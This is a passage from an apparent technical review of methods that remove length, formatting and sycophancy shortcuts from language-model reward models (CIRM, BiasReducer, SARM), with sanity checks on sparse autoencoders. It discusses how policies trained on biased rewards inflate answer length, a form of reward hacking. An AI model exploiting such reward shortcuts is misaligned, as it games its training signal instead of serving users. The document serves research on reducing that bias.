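| FsfairX, CIRM | 88.95% | 75.74% | 49.04% |
| FsfairX, length curve | 59.64% | 74.13% | 80.07% |

A method that removes a style shortcut should lower accuracy on Easy. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the large losses there, but this may mean that the shortcut remains. Evidence from labelling new preference data suggests this for FsfairX, which chose the longer response 63.19% of the time without CIRM and 63.35% with it. For GRM, the figure fell from 54.85% to 51.71%, so CIRM did have some effect on length in that model.

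In the autumn leaves example, CIRM reverses FsfairX's preference for the long, false answer. The false answer's lead of 0.0156 becomes a deficit of 0.0625, which lowers its preference probability from 0.504 to 0.484. A comparison this close can flip after a very small change.

When a Llama policy was trained on CIRM's labels, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. Its answers stayed about as long as before, at roughly 2,200 and 2,350, so the gains don't show that CIRM reduced a preference for length.

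Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, as with the Markdown features. For length, most were in the query projections, the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens a position reads from. Shinoda and colleagues consider this reasonable because the last token has to gather information from the whole text. But a neuron that correlates with length doesn't necessarily affect the reward. Some correlations will also arise by chance when selecting from so many neurons. Even if none of GRM's 1.25 million neurons had any relation to length, the top 5,000 would have correlations above about 0.12 in 500 independent examples.

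### Learning a feature for each attribute

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) assigns features to attributes during training instead of searching for matching features afterwards. It trains an autoencoder on the differences between the final states of chosen and rejected responses, and reserves one feature for each named attribute, such as length, formatting, confidence or sycophancy. The length feature has to follow natural differences in word count and move in the right direction when a rewriter lengthens or shortens a response. A separate training term absorbs changes common to all rewrites, such as the rewriter's style.

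The method then computes C, the covariance between the hidden state and the attribute's feature, and edits the reward head:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

With λ = 1, this edit is the same as removing the length direction from the final state, except that it removes C instead. If a feature could only be 0 or 1, C would point in the same direction as the difference between the average states with and without the attribute. BiasReducer therefore refines direction removal by using the autoencoder to measure the attribute.

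It sets λ separately for each attribute, choosing the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on validation data by more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the edits by how strongly the reward varies with each attribute and by how much each edit changes the scores. This doesn't require knowing which responses people preferred. The version that combines several edits gave these average accuracies across five reward models:

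| Benchmark | Original | Further training with an existing debiasing method | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard only | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The first two benchmarks are an incomplete test because they contain only cases in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. An edit that made a model penalize elaborate responses would also do well on them. With the length curve, FsfairX scored 80.07% on Hard but only 59.64% on Easy, so the Easy results matter as much as the Hard ones. The limit on lost validation accuracy partly protects against this overcorrection.

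Training a policy provides better evidence about length. The average answer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy grew from 274 to 331 words when trained with the original Mistral reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. The answers from the edited model's policy also scored slightly higher with a language-model judge (4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29). A Llama policy's average answer went from 301 words to 318 with the original reward model and 291 with the edited one, at nearly equal quality.

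When Liu and colleagues edited the reward head along the feature's own decoder direction d instead of C, the single-edit version gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 points using C. A feature can thus track an attribute even when its decoder direction is of little use for removing the attribute's effect. C includes everything that varies with the feature in the data, which makes the edit stronger but may also remove legitimate information.

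### Features built into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the reconstruction problem by making the features part of the reward model. They first train an autoencoder on a language model's middle layer, using the last token of each sentence so that the features describe more than single words. Then they discard the later layers and the decoder, freeze the encoder, and train a reward head on its features:

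r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ.

In this model, called SARM, each feature's contribution is exactly zⱼwⱼ, with no error term and no later layers to alter it. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a larger Skywork model.

Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of one safety feature to show that people can adjust such a model. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a comparable test for length or formatting.

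How informative an exact split is depends on how accurately the features are labelled. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "Ethical considerations", but one of its three printed examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions, so the feature might partly reward a polite ending. Training also changes the layers below the frozen encoder, so a feature may no longer respond to what it did before. Zhang and colleagues therefore derive their feature descriptions from the trained reward model.

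Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered the benchmark score from 73.6 to 68.4, so the pretrained features clearly help. But the random version still beat ArmoRM, which scored 66.5, and the reward it assigns splits just as exactly into named parts. Neither good accuracy nor a complete split therefore guarantees that the parts are meaningful.

### Randomisation checks on sparse autoencoders

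Researchers have begun to apply the logic of the saliency-map checks to autoencoders, though mostly on ordinary language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then measured how well the description predicted which tokens activated it. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar.

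Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens in every layer, while those in trained models became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. An autoencoder could therefore easily find a detector for double asterisks in a network that has learned nothing. The dictionary for the Markdown features also came from a base model with no preference training, so the existence of these features is not evidence of what the reward model prefers. All the evidence for a shortcut comes from switching them off.

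Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or allowed each decoder direction to move only slightly from its random starting point. These restricted versions came close to fully trained ones on the usual measures:

| Measure | Restricted versions | Fully trained |
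|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Requiring a direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point leaves more room for learning than it may seem, because the direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with one that was initially at right angles to it. A good score under this restriction therefore doesn't show that random directions are enough.

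Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, which keeps the K largest activations and resembles the autoencoders used for the Markdown features and SARM, recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. If the same holds for reward models, frequent markers such as asterisks should be easier to find than a rare phrase or a subtle tone.

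*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives a less pessimistic result. A random encoder with the same number of active features scored well below a real one on all six benchmarks it tested. However, three of the benchmarks use only the encoder, so their scores didn't change when the decoder's directions were shuffled among the features. Shuffling gives each feature the wrong d, so a good score on those three benchmarks can't justify calculating a feature's effect on reward from w·d.

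For reward models, the most useful check would be to repeat the Markdown experiment with 100 random sets of ten features from the same layers, matched to the selected features for average activation, with the reconstructions kept in place each time. If these sets changed Skywork's accuracy on Hard by about 2 points in either direction, the gain of 9.2 points would be far outside the range expected by chance. If many of them raised it by 8 or 9 points, the gain would come from the reconstruction rather than the Markdown features.
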